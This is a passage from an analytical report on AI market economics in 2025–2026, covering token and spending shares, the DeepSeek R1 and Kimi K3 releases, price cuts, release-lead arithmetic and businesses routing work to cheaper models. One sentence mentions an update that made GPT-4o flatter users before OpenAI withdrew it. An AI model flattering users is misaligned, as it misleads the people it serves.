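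The two shares differ because tokens vary so much in price. If Anthropic had 12% of tokens and half of spending, its average token cost about seven times as much as everyone else's:

relative price = (50 ÷ 12) ÷ (50 ÷ 88) ≈ 7.3

A single company can produce the same pattern. Suppose it spends $5 on a million Claude tokens to write difficult software, and $1.80 on nine million tokens from an open model to sort customer emails. Claude accounts for 10% of the company's tokens but 74% of its spending. If the company then starts sorting ten times as many emails, Claude's share of tokens falls to about 1%, even though the company uses Claude as much as before.

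Agents widen the gap between token use and spending. Requests in which a model uses an outside tool grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026, but their share of spending rose more slowly because the price per token fell. By then, roughly two fifths to half of all tokens were text that a model had recently processed and was processing again at a discount, so token counts increasingly reflect how often software resends the same text.

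Customers on OpenRouter were using Anthropic's models more, even though Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen. At its peak in early 2025, Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens, which would have been less than 900 billion a week even at April's higher volume. In the summer of 2026, it had 12% of more than 20 trillion a week, or at least 2.4 trillion.

Spending is a better guide than volume to an AI developer's incentives, because it pays for the next model. If the threshold view is right, the frontier's share of spending should fall, and a drop from 62% to about half would be a small step in that direction. But the two figures come from different sources, and Anthropic's sales include older and smaller models. On this evidence, cheap open models accounted for most of the volume by mid-2026 but not most of the spending.

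Most of the money spent on open models did not go to the companies that trained them. When a customer pays an independent host to run one of DeepSeek's models, the host keeps the payment and doesn't have to pay DeepSeek anything. So when spending moves from Claude to an independently hosted open model, Anthropic has less money for frontier research, and research elsewhere gets no matching increase.

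It also moves work beyond the original developer's control. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because it ran the model itself. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 hosts on OpenRouter. If DeepSeek had discovered a dangerous fault in the model, each host would have had to decide for itself whether to stop selling it, and anyone who had downloaded it could have kept using it.

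## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: cheap open models close to the frontier

How much a developer earns from a new model depends on how soon a competitor sells an equivalent for less. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, came close enough to the frontier to alarm investors. R1 was extremely cheap and K3 wasn't, so comparing them helps separate investors' fear of cheap AI from their fear of one more competitor.

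### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone download, run and modify it. R1 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and roughly matched it on tests of mathematics and science. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares the prices of a million tokens of output, which were $2.19 for R1, $10 for GPT-4o, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

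DeepSeek also said that the computing used to train R1's underlying model cost only $5.6 million. A later peer-reviewed account put the cost of the stage that taught R1 to reason at about $294,000. Stanford University's AI Index estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Most of the DeepSeek figures came from the company itself, and the research firm SemiAnalysis soon questioned them.

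The $5.6 million also leaves out earlier research and experiments. Vipra and Korinek (2024) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that estimates for other models usually leave out trial runs too. This makes the comparison fairer than it first looks, but a company that wants to build its own R1 also has to pay for its failed experiments.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and second on a test of long office projects.

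K3 charged half as much per token of output as Sol, but it used a lot of tokens. It wrote about 130 million during Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median model wrote 63 million. The cost of running all the tests, which Taboga also reports, is therefore a better guide to what customers would pay:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
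| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29% cheaper than Sol on this measure, but about half as fast. Two slightly weaker models, one of them open, did the same tests for less than a third of K3's cost. Moonshot also ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

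### How share prices moved

Taboga compared share prices just before and after each release. For R1 he used the period from 24 to 27 January, because prices moved only after people had tried the model and analysts had written about it.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
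| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell almost equally after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 made investors doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected, while K3 did not raise that doubt and mainly threatened companies selling similar models. Zhipu had made the best open model until K3 appeared. Alibaba also makes open models, but it has a cloud business and many other products that help it earn money from them.

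He did not estimate how much of each fall the release caused. The figures are changes between two closing prices, one trading day apart for R1 and two for K3. A fuller study would subtract the change expected from the overall market's movement. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, for example, 3 points of each fall would be ordinary, which leaves 14 points in January 2025 and 1.6 in July 2026. The January fall is hard to explain without R1, but the July fall could easily have come from something else, since chip shares were already under pressure that week and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

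The contrast between the two episodes is also incomplete, because Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025. If they had, those shares might have fallen after R1 too.

After K3's release, futures linked to Anthropic's value fell by 1.8% and those linked to OpenAI's fell by 5.0%. These futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed, and the markets may have been too thin for us to infer much from the prices. But traders don't seem to have thought K3 would wipe out frontier developers' profits.

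### Why customers might stay

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, of which the model is only one part. The rest includes software that manages long tasks, connections to a company's files, enough computing power to answer quickly, and a supplier that the customer can hold to a contract. Switching suppliers is also disruptive, because staff lose their chat history and engineers have to rebuild integrations, reset permissions and retest instructions they had tuned to the old model.

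Taboga's main evidence is Nagle and Yue's finding that customers on OpenRouter paid much more for closed models than for open ones of similar measured quality. This is weak evidence of switching costs, because changing models there can take one line of code. Those customers were more likely paying for reliability or trust. He also cites a company that did switch, the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

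Switching costs weaken a developer's incentive to train a better model, because customers who find it hard to leave keep paying for the current one. Government restrictions on Chinese models could have a similar effect. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and then joined OpenAI, predicted the day after K3's release that federal agencies would create enough regulatory risk around these models to make banks and other regulated companies avoid them. American developers, including Ball's employer, would then have longer to sell each model at a premium.

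Taboga also compares open models with the open-source software of the 1990s. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Profits moved to other parts of the industry, but firms whose main product had a free substitute could still lose badly. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to this risk than Google because they depend much more on selling access to models.

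### Does a short lead leave enough profit?

Ball's essay "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do" argued that it may not. In the passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June, Ball wrote that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, and warned that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which developers make their money.

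In July he applied the same reasoning to K3. According to a copy posted by onusoz (2026), he wrote on X that "open-weight models deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, such as spending on data centres). Interconnects' newsletter post *Kimi K3* agrees and describes two ways this could happen. Open models could lower closed developers' margins, leaving them less profit to put into the next model. Investors could also expect smaller long-run profits and so provide less capital.

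Ball had an obvious interest in the argument, since open models compete with OpenAI. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, replied that progress should include how quickly people put AI to use, as Chizhik (2026) reported in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. Open models clearly speed up adoption, but Ball had separated adoption from development, so Chilson's reply doesn't address the claim that open models slow development.

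The opposite argument starts from the same facts. If a laboratory stops training better models, competitors catch up and undercut it, as the newsletter writer thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*. Only developers at the frontier can then make a profit, so a developer that wants one has to keep improving its models.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how much revenue a developer has. Suppose that each new model costs $3 billion and that the gross margin is 50%, as in the first section's break-even example. Suppose also that some customers pay only for the best model and leave as soon as a cheaper one matches it. To keep them, the developer has to release a new model every time its lead runs out:

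yearly training bill = $3 billion × (12 ÷ lead time in months)

With a six-month lead, a company needs two models a year, which cost $6 billion. With a four-month lead it needs three, which cost $9 billion, and with a two-month lead it needs six, which cost $18 billion. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue from these customers makes $20 billion of gross profit, so it can afford any of the three schedules. A company with $15 billion of revenue makes $7.5 billion, which is enough for the six-month schedule but not the four-month one.

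A shorter lead therefore makes a rich developer spend more on training and a poorer one give up. Revenue growth since 2023 has moved OpenAI and Anthropic towards the first group. The example assumes that every model costs the same, although a developer in a hurry could release smaller improvements for less. The effect also depends on how many of a company's customers insist on the best model, which no developer has disclosed.

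### Competition at the frontier and behind it

Vipra and Korinek expected the market for frontier models to tend towards concentration, with intense competition behind the frontier, where training is cheaper. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, and one model can serve many industries, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. Few companies could afford to compete at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek cite estimates of $100 million to train GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, with training costs roughly tripling every year.

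The top of the market looked concentrated in February 2024, when OpenAI and Google scored about 90% on a widely used knowledge test and the next company, Mistral, scored 81%. It looked much less concentrated by July 2026, when Interconnects ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Zhipu as the top five, with Google seventh. The argument that frontier developers can stay profitable is weaker if many companies are at the frontier. Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that most developers use much the same science and data and get similar results, and that nobody has yet found a network effect that would let one of them stay ahead.

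The cost of running a model limits how much a copier can hurt the original developer. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that this cost grows with sales, whoever trained the model. If a developer spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, a host running an equally demanding open model would lose money by charging less than about half the developer's price. The host could charge less if the open model needed less computing, as R1 did.

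Rising costs might also reduce the number of developers at the frontier again. Matsuoka (2026), a Japanese supercomputing researcher, estimated in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that a frontier training run cost $1.5 billion in 2026. He assumed that each year developers would use 2.5 times as much computing and its unit cost would fall by 25%. The cost of a run would then grow by a factor of 1.875 a year, reaching about $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stayed scarce. But the cost of reaching the previous frontier by building on open models would fall towards $5 million.

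At a 50% margin and with a four-month lead, an $18 billion model would have to bring in $108 billion of extra annualised revenue to recover its cost, which is more than Anthropic's entire run rate in October 2026. Matsuoka's figures are projections from assumed rates, and K3 is a reason to doubt the lowest projected costs, since Moonshot needed a very large model to get so close to the frontier.

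### Spending after R1

If cheap imitation discourages investment, the companies that buy the most chips should have cut back after January 2025. They did the opposite. The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars, from the companies' own reports, with the plans for 2025 that they announced or confirmed within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares:

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Planned for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
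|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 131 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 |

Meta then planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Matsuoka. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so investors who sold its shares because of R1 were wrong about chip demand, at least over that period.

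This spending is only a rough measure of the incentive to build more capable models, because the same data centres also run existing models and serve cloud customers. Meta uses AI to sell advertising, and could keep doing so even if nobody paid for a model. We also can't tell from the totals what the companies would have spent if R1 had never appeared.

These firms kept spending, which may prove to be a mistake. Matsuoka calculated that demand for tokens would have to roughly double every year for four years for the announced data centres to earn back their cost. He gave a 25% probability to a crash in which models become interchangeable and prices collapse.

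### The lag in 2026

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months in the autumn of 2026, Yeni Şafak reported. After K3's release, Interconnects had put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. In the $3 billion example, a gap of six to nine months requires $8 billion to $12 billion of extra annualised revenue, and a gap of three to five months requires $14 billion to $24 billion.

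The lag depends on the test. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. On that index, an open model had overtaken OpenAI's best in under two months, although Moonshot didn't plan to publish the weights until early November. But in long coding sessions, Ball found the original K3 only about level with the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Such sessions are closer than the index to the work that earns frontier developers most of their money.

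Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and took first place on the index. Anthropic could not have trained the model in that time, so K3 could have affected only the model's release date. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but he found no public evidence that they do.

### The price cuts

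OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the second half of 2026, much more for small models than for their best ones. The table compares the price of a million output tokens across successive versions of each model. Its sources are OpenAI's June announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026), Willison's later pricing posts (2026), and Taboga.

| Model | Summer 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
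| OpenAI Luna | $6.00 | $0.50 | −92% |
| OpenAI Sol | $30.00 | $10.00 | −67% |
| OpenAI Astra | $50.00 (September) | $40.00 | −20% |
| Claude Haiku | $5.00 | $0.50 | −90% |
| Claude Opus | $25.00 | $20.00 | −20% |
| Claude Fable | $50.00 | $40.00 | −20% |

In September, Astra replaced Sol as OpenAI's best model, at a higher price. OpenAI's cheapest model in November cost a twelfth as much as its cheapest in June. As a result, the best model went from costing five times as much per token as the cheapest in June to 80 times as much in November. This is close to Vipra and Korinek's prediction of fierce competition behind the frontier and a premium for models at it.

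Open models were only one cause of the price cuts. OpenAI credited its July cuts to efficiency, and said that Sol had rewritten some of its software and reduced serving costs by 20% (Willison, 2026). A 20% saving can't by itself explain an 80% cut in Luna's price, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a lower margin. The July cut also made Luna cheaper than one of Google's small closed models, and by November Meta was selling a small closed model at the same price as Luna and Haiku.

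Price per token can also be a misleading measure of what a model costs to use. Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than Astra in October, but running Artificial Analysis's tests cost $8,708 with Opus 5.5 and $5,324 with Astra.

If frontier models keep their price premium, a small share of queries could fund their development. An investor told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose every query uses the same number of tokens, and the price per million tokens is $40 for the 5% and 50 cents for the rest. The 5% would then account for 81% of spending. If competition pushed the frontier price down to $5, their share would be only 34%, and total spending would fall by about 70%.

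The frontier price did come under some pressure. K3.1 Pro cost $10, and within four weeks of its release Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new top model at 20% below the old price. K3.1 Pro was not the only reason for the cuts, because customers had also been moving work from both companies' top models to Opus 5.5, which cost half as much.

### What a shorter lead means for safety

In the break-even example, a developer with a four-month lead has about 17 weeks to earn $3 billion of gross profit, so each week of extra testing costs it about $175 million. With a two-month lead, it has half the time to earn the same amount, so each week of extra testing costs about $350 million.

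*Moonshot's Red Queen*, from the newsletter mtslive, measures the lead from an earlier date, when the developer finishes the main stage of training. Anthropic reached that point with its Mythos model in February 2026 but did not release Fable 5, the public version, until June. If a rival needs five months from that point to match the model, a developer that spends four of them on testing and restricted access has one month to sell it before the rival catches up. K3 arrived about a month after Fable 5, though it was less capable.

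This calculation assumes that rivals' schedules don't depend on when the frontier model is released. Some rivals may learn from that model, though, and they can't start until they have access to it. Testing it for another month before release would delay those rivals by a month too, so the developer's lead over them wouldn't change. Similarly, if frontier developers slowed down, imitators would have less to copy and would also slow down.

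Suppose the frontier gains 12 points a year on some test and open models are four months, or 4 points, behind. The frontier then slows to 6 points a year. If open-model developers can only repeat what others did four months earlier, they will soon slow to the same rate and stay four months behind. If they can make 12 points of progress a year on their own, they will catch up in eight months.

Moonshot probably falls between the two. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training, a practice called distillation. It attributed about 3.4 million queries to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Ball and Interconnects both doubt that distillation explains much of K3's performance.

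Copying answers may also not be enough, because a model that has learned only from another's successful work has had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Small errors add up over many steps, as in the earlier coding example, so distillation should work better for short test questions than for the long tasks on which developers earn a premium. But imitators can also read published research, hire people, or skip experiments that a rival's product has shown to be unnecessary. Slowing the frontier would probably slow imitators somewhat, but by less than supporters of a slowdown hope if companies such as Moonshot can increasingly do the research themselves.

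A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies. Interconnects therefore argues that open models should trail the most capable closed ones by several months, so that people have time to prepare. It says that even an open version of Mythos would have done little harm in July 2026, but predicts that this won't remain true of much stronger models. It also counts the slower investment Ball complained about as a benefit, because it would give society more time to deal with each new ability.

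Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model that can find security flaws, only to a small group of organisations so that they could repair important software. This works best if they finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model. mtslive argues that if an open equivalent is two months away, withholding the model from other defenders may be riskier than sharing it with them, and that a programme that works for 100 companies may not work for 10,000.

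## Businesses that cut their AI bills with smaller and specialised models

Cheap models reduce a frontier developer's sales only if customers move work to them. Several large companies did this in 2026, mostly because their AI bills had grown faster than planned. Their decisions are the best evidence for the threshold view, because they had already used frontier models on their own work and knew what they would lose by switching.

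### Exhausted budgets and caps

Uber is the best-documented example. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. Uber confirmed that it had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, such as Claude Code (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). Staff can ask to exceed the limit.

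Bills rose partly because suppliers began charging business customers by use instead of a flat subscription, and partly because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) reported that some companies were paying millions of dollars a month by July. Most companies spent much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 business customers and found that most had introduced budgets, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. Some capped spending at $250 or $500 per employee a month, and a few technology companies allowed about $2,000.

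Some of the early spending was waste. Meta employees competed on an internal leaderboard of the biggest AI users, and some reportedly left agents running for hours just to use up tokens. Amazon also had a leaderboard but had scrapped it by June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). AI developers lose this kind of revenue when managers start checking the bills, however good the models are.

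A cap is therefore weak evidence that cheaper models are good enough. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, complained instead that he found it very hard to connect heavy AI use with more useful features for customers. If the extra code isn't worth having, a company has little reason to buy it from a cheap model either. Microsoft began cancelling most of its internal Claude Code licences in May, according to PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders* (2026). But it moved the engineers to GitHub Copilot, which it owns, so it may simply have preferred its own product. The caps could still have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, since many companies introduced them in the months just before.

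### How routing cuts a bill

Model routing is better evidence, because the company has to decide which work needs a frontier model. ChatGPT's router chose among OpenAI's own models, but a business router can choose among several suppliers. It typically works in four steps:

1. The software examines a request, including its length, its subject and any attached files.
2. It estimates which models can handle the request. It may use fixed rules or records of how each model did on similar work, or it may give a cheap model a list of options and ask it to choose.
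3. It sends the request to the cheapest model that it expects to do the job well enough.
4. Some systems then check the answer and pass the request to a stronger model if the first one failed.

Sajit Vijayakumar, who runs the banking software company Infosys Finacle, described the fourth step in Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*. His clients start with open models on their own chips, and the system automatically moves a task to the next model up when the first can't do it.

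Take a hypothetical company that sends 10 million requests a month to a frontier model at 10 cents each, for a bill of $1 million. It then moves 80% of them to a model that costs one tenth as much:

new bill = 2 million × $0.10 + 8 million × $0.01 = $280,000

The bill falls by 72%. The frontier model now handles only a fifth of the requests but accounts for about 71% of what the company still spends. Other assumptions change both results:

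| Assumption | New bill | Saving | Frontier model's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of requests move to a model costing a tenth as much | $280,000 | 72% | 71% |
| The same, but the hard requests use five times as many tokens as the easy ones | $600,000 | 40% | 93% |
| Every request goes to the cheap model first, and 20% then go to the frontier model as well | $300,000 | 70% | 67% |
| 80% of requests move to a model costing a hundredth as much | $208,000 | 79% | 96% |

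The second row is probably closest to coding, where difficult tasks take many more steps. The last row follows a forecast by Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He expected 80% of AI work to move to models 99% cheaper within 12 to 18 months, according to 鉅亨網's *AI算力成本風暴來襲 Coinbase執行長：八成工作將轉向廉價模型*. Even then, nearly all of the customer's remaining spending would go to frontier models. But in three of the four cases, the frontier developer's sales to this customer fall from $1 million to $200,000, and the customer would have to send it five times as many hard tasks to bring those sales back to $1 million.

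Routing can also cost money if the cheap model makes more mistakes. Suppose it handles 8 million requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong when the frontier model would have got them right. That adds 160,000 mistakes a month, so the $720,000 saving is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than $4.50 on average. A clumsy email summary probably costs less than that, but a wrong payment could cost far more.

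The router also has to judge how hard a task is before any work starts. A request to fix a failing test may need one changed line or a redesign of the whole program. Shriyash Upadhyay, who founded the router company Martian, said that choosing the best model from a user's first prompt is hard even for sophisticated routers (潘, *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*).

Switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task can cancel the saving. The new model has to process the whole record for the first time, so the company loses the old model's discount on text it has recently processed. If that discount is 90%, a new model at a tenth of the old one's normal price costs as much for that first pass as the old model would at the discounted price.

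A company can avoid both problems by having a strong model plan a complex task and cheaper models carry out the routine parts. In The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs*, Adam Swick of OpenRouter called this a common pattern. The company still needs a frontier model for every difficult project, but it buys far fewer tokens from that model.

### What AT&T, Uber and Coinbase saved

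AT&T cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56% by routing queries among models, and the quality of the results fell by only 2%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The figures come from Mark Austin, vice president in charge of AI for AT&T's employees. The company wants open models to handle 60% to 70% of employees' queries in the coming years, up from 40%, while its spending on Anthropic and OpenAI stays flat. If the average price of a closed-model query did not change, total queries would grow by 50% to 100% under that plan, with all the growth on open models.

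*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber kept its total AI spending stable after April, although its weekly agent requests were 9.4 times as high in August as in February. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and reused more text that a model had already processed. The cost per request on any one model fell by about 34% from its April peak, enough to pay for about 52% more requests with the same spending. If requests grew by more than that after April, the switch to cheaper models must have offset the remaining cost.

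Coinbase made two Chinese open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, the default for its engineers. Armstrong said in June that the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half while using more tokens than ever, but he gave no dollar amounts. 高 reported in *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi* that engineers could still choose a frontier model and that Armstrong recommended one for complex planning.

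Much of Coinbase's saving may have come from reusing text rather than from cheap models. In one chat application, it raised the share of input text it could reuse at a discount from 5% to 60%. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, this change cuts input costs by 52% with the same model.

Of the three companies, only Coinbase reported spending less overall. But flat spending by large customers is also a problem for a developer whose investors expect rapid growth. Some customers save money by switching to a cheaper model from the same developer. The software company Palantir said it cut the cost of one task by 97% by moving it from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, so OpenAI kept the customer but lost most of the revenue from that task. Andi Gutmans of Google Cloud told Business Standard that most of its customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash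 is so capable. His remark is more convincing than the same claim from a company that sells only cheap models, because Google would earn more per token from Pro.

### Specialised models

A company can also train a smaller or cheaper model on material from its own field, hoping that the extra training will make up for the model's limitations.

A general model soon overtook one early specialised model. *BloombergGPT* (2023), by Shijie Wu and colleagues, describes a financial model with 50 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on some of the same tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 got about 76% right on questions that required calculations from company reports,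 compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. The specialised model stayed slightly ahead at picking out the names of people and organisations. GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger, so the comparison shows only that a bigger general model could beat a smaller specialised one, and the financial training may still have helped.

Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, built Composer 2, a model for programming only, from Kimi K2.5, a general open model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two stages of further training. In the first, the model learned from a large collection of text that was mostly code. In the second, it attempted programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor product. Attempts scored higher for correct code, good style and clear communication, and lower for taking more steps. Each extra step lowered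 the score less on long tasks than on short ones, so the model learned to finish easy jobs quickly and spend longer on hard ones.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) compared the result with two frontier models of the time:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Score on CursorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $2.50 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25.00 | 58.2 |
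| GPT-5.4 | $15.00 | 63.9 |

Cursor wrote this test from its own engineers' sessions and trained Composer in the same software that its customers use, which probably gave Composer an advantage. But the tasks are closer to real work than those in most public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on two widely used public tests. Any advantage Composer has in Cursor's software also benefits people who program in it. Composer 2 therefore shows that a specialised model can come close to the frontier in one field at a tenth of the price of Opus.

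Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, a general model, so it is not evidence that specialised models can do without general ones. Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch, and admitted the omission after Kimi's developers recognised their model. A Cursor employee then said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share of the computing at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Shares of computing are a poor guide to how much Composer gained from Kimi, because the later training could only build on abilities that the model already had.

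Cursor later moved away from this approach, announcing in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it may phase out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A company that drops these models needs another general model to build on, or enough money to train its own. At least in this case, success with a specialised model led to more spending on large-scale training.

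The Indian AI company Fractal gave another example of specialised models taking work from general ones. An Australian bank had launched a product built on a frontier model for about 30,000 customers and wanted to offer it to 2 million. Fractal advised the bank to train an open model on its own data, which would be faster and cheaper. Fractal sells this kind of advice, but the reasoning is sound. A bank with few users cares mainly about whether the product works, but running costs matter far more when it has 67 times as many. The frontier developer then earns money while the bank tests the product but loses the business once the product succeeds.

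### Surveys and spending records

The companies above chose to publicise their savings, so they may not be typical. Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed senior executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026). YipitData's *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (2026) used records of smaller businesses' spending on cloud services. The Daily Upside reported on a survey by the research firm IDC about the use of Chinese models.

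| Source | Sample | Main result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives, not chosen at random; published January 2026 | Average spending on models was about $7 million, and companies expected it to reach $11.6 million in a year | Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI |
| YipitData | Nearly 3,000 small and mid-sized customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds, with about $3 billion of spending; July 2026 | Spending on open models was minimal, with no sign of a shift towards them | Sells data to investors |
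| IDC | 260 decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees | 47% used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and 20% used them extensively | Sells market research |

The IDC and YipitData results conflict less than they seem to, because IDC counted companies while YipitData counted dollars. Cheap models can do much of a company's AI work and still account for a small part of its AI spending, as they did on OpenRouter.

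YipitData also can't see all AI spending. A company that runs an open model on rented chips pays for the chips, so the cost may not appear as spending on a model. Purchases through OpenRouter or directly from DeepSeek don't go through Amazon or Google. Still, YipitData looked at the kind of business most likely to switch and found no movement, which is strong evidence against the claim that most customers were leaving frontier models in mid-2026. The claim may have been premature, because YipitData published in the same month that Kimi K3 came out.

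Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, the company's newest models when the survey appeared. OpenAI's customers still made heavy use of older models, often because these "work well enough". Anthropic led in software development and OpenAI in general chatbots and customer support, so the difference may come more from the type of work than from the supplier. This fits the OpenRouter data, in which programmers adopted new models first. But the executives answered while companies were still encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, before the budget crises of the spring.

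The work of switching may explain some of the loyalty to older models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working product within the past year. Among that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. This extra work protects frontier developers from cheap rivals for a while. It also makes a business that has spent a month moving to a cheap model unlikely to move back for a slightly better one.

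### Do cheap models create demand for better ones?

Azeem Azhar argues that cheap models lead consumers to form habits that later require a frontier model. The same could happen with businesses. A company might start by summarising documents with a cheap model, learn to trust it, and then want an agent that can handle a whole insurance claim.

Wang and colleagues offer some support for this idea. In an earlier survey, developers rated how likely they were to recommend Microsoft Copilot, and their ratings fell by 48 points after they had tried Cursor. This shows that people can become dissatisfied with a product once they know a better one, but not that using the weaker product made them look for something better, or that they would pay ten times as much for it. Cursor and Copilot are also applications, so the difference may have come from their design rather than from the models behind them.

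Coinbase and Uber provide mixed evidence. Armstrong said that 91% of Coinbase's engineers had never reached their old usage limits, so the limits weren't restricting most of them even before the company changed the default. Uber's staff, however, found many more uses for agents within six months. Uber offset the cost of that growth mainly by making each request cheaper, and Mills reported in August that the company's bill had not surged again.

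A better test would follow businesses that began with a cheap model and compare their later spending on frontier models with that of similar businesses that began with a frontier model or no model. At Coinbase, the simplest measure would be whether engineers override the cheap default more often as they gain experience. Until someone publishes such data, the argument is plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, the new demand for frontier models has to arrive before cheap models can do the harder work too.

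### Narrower products and safety

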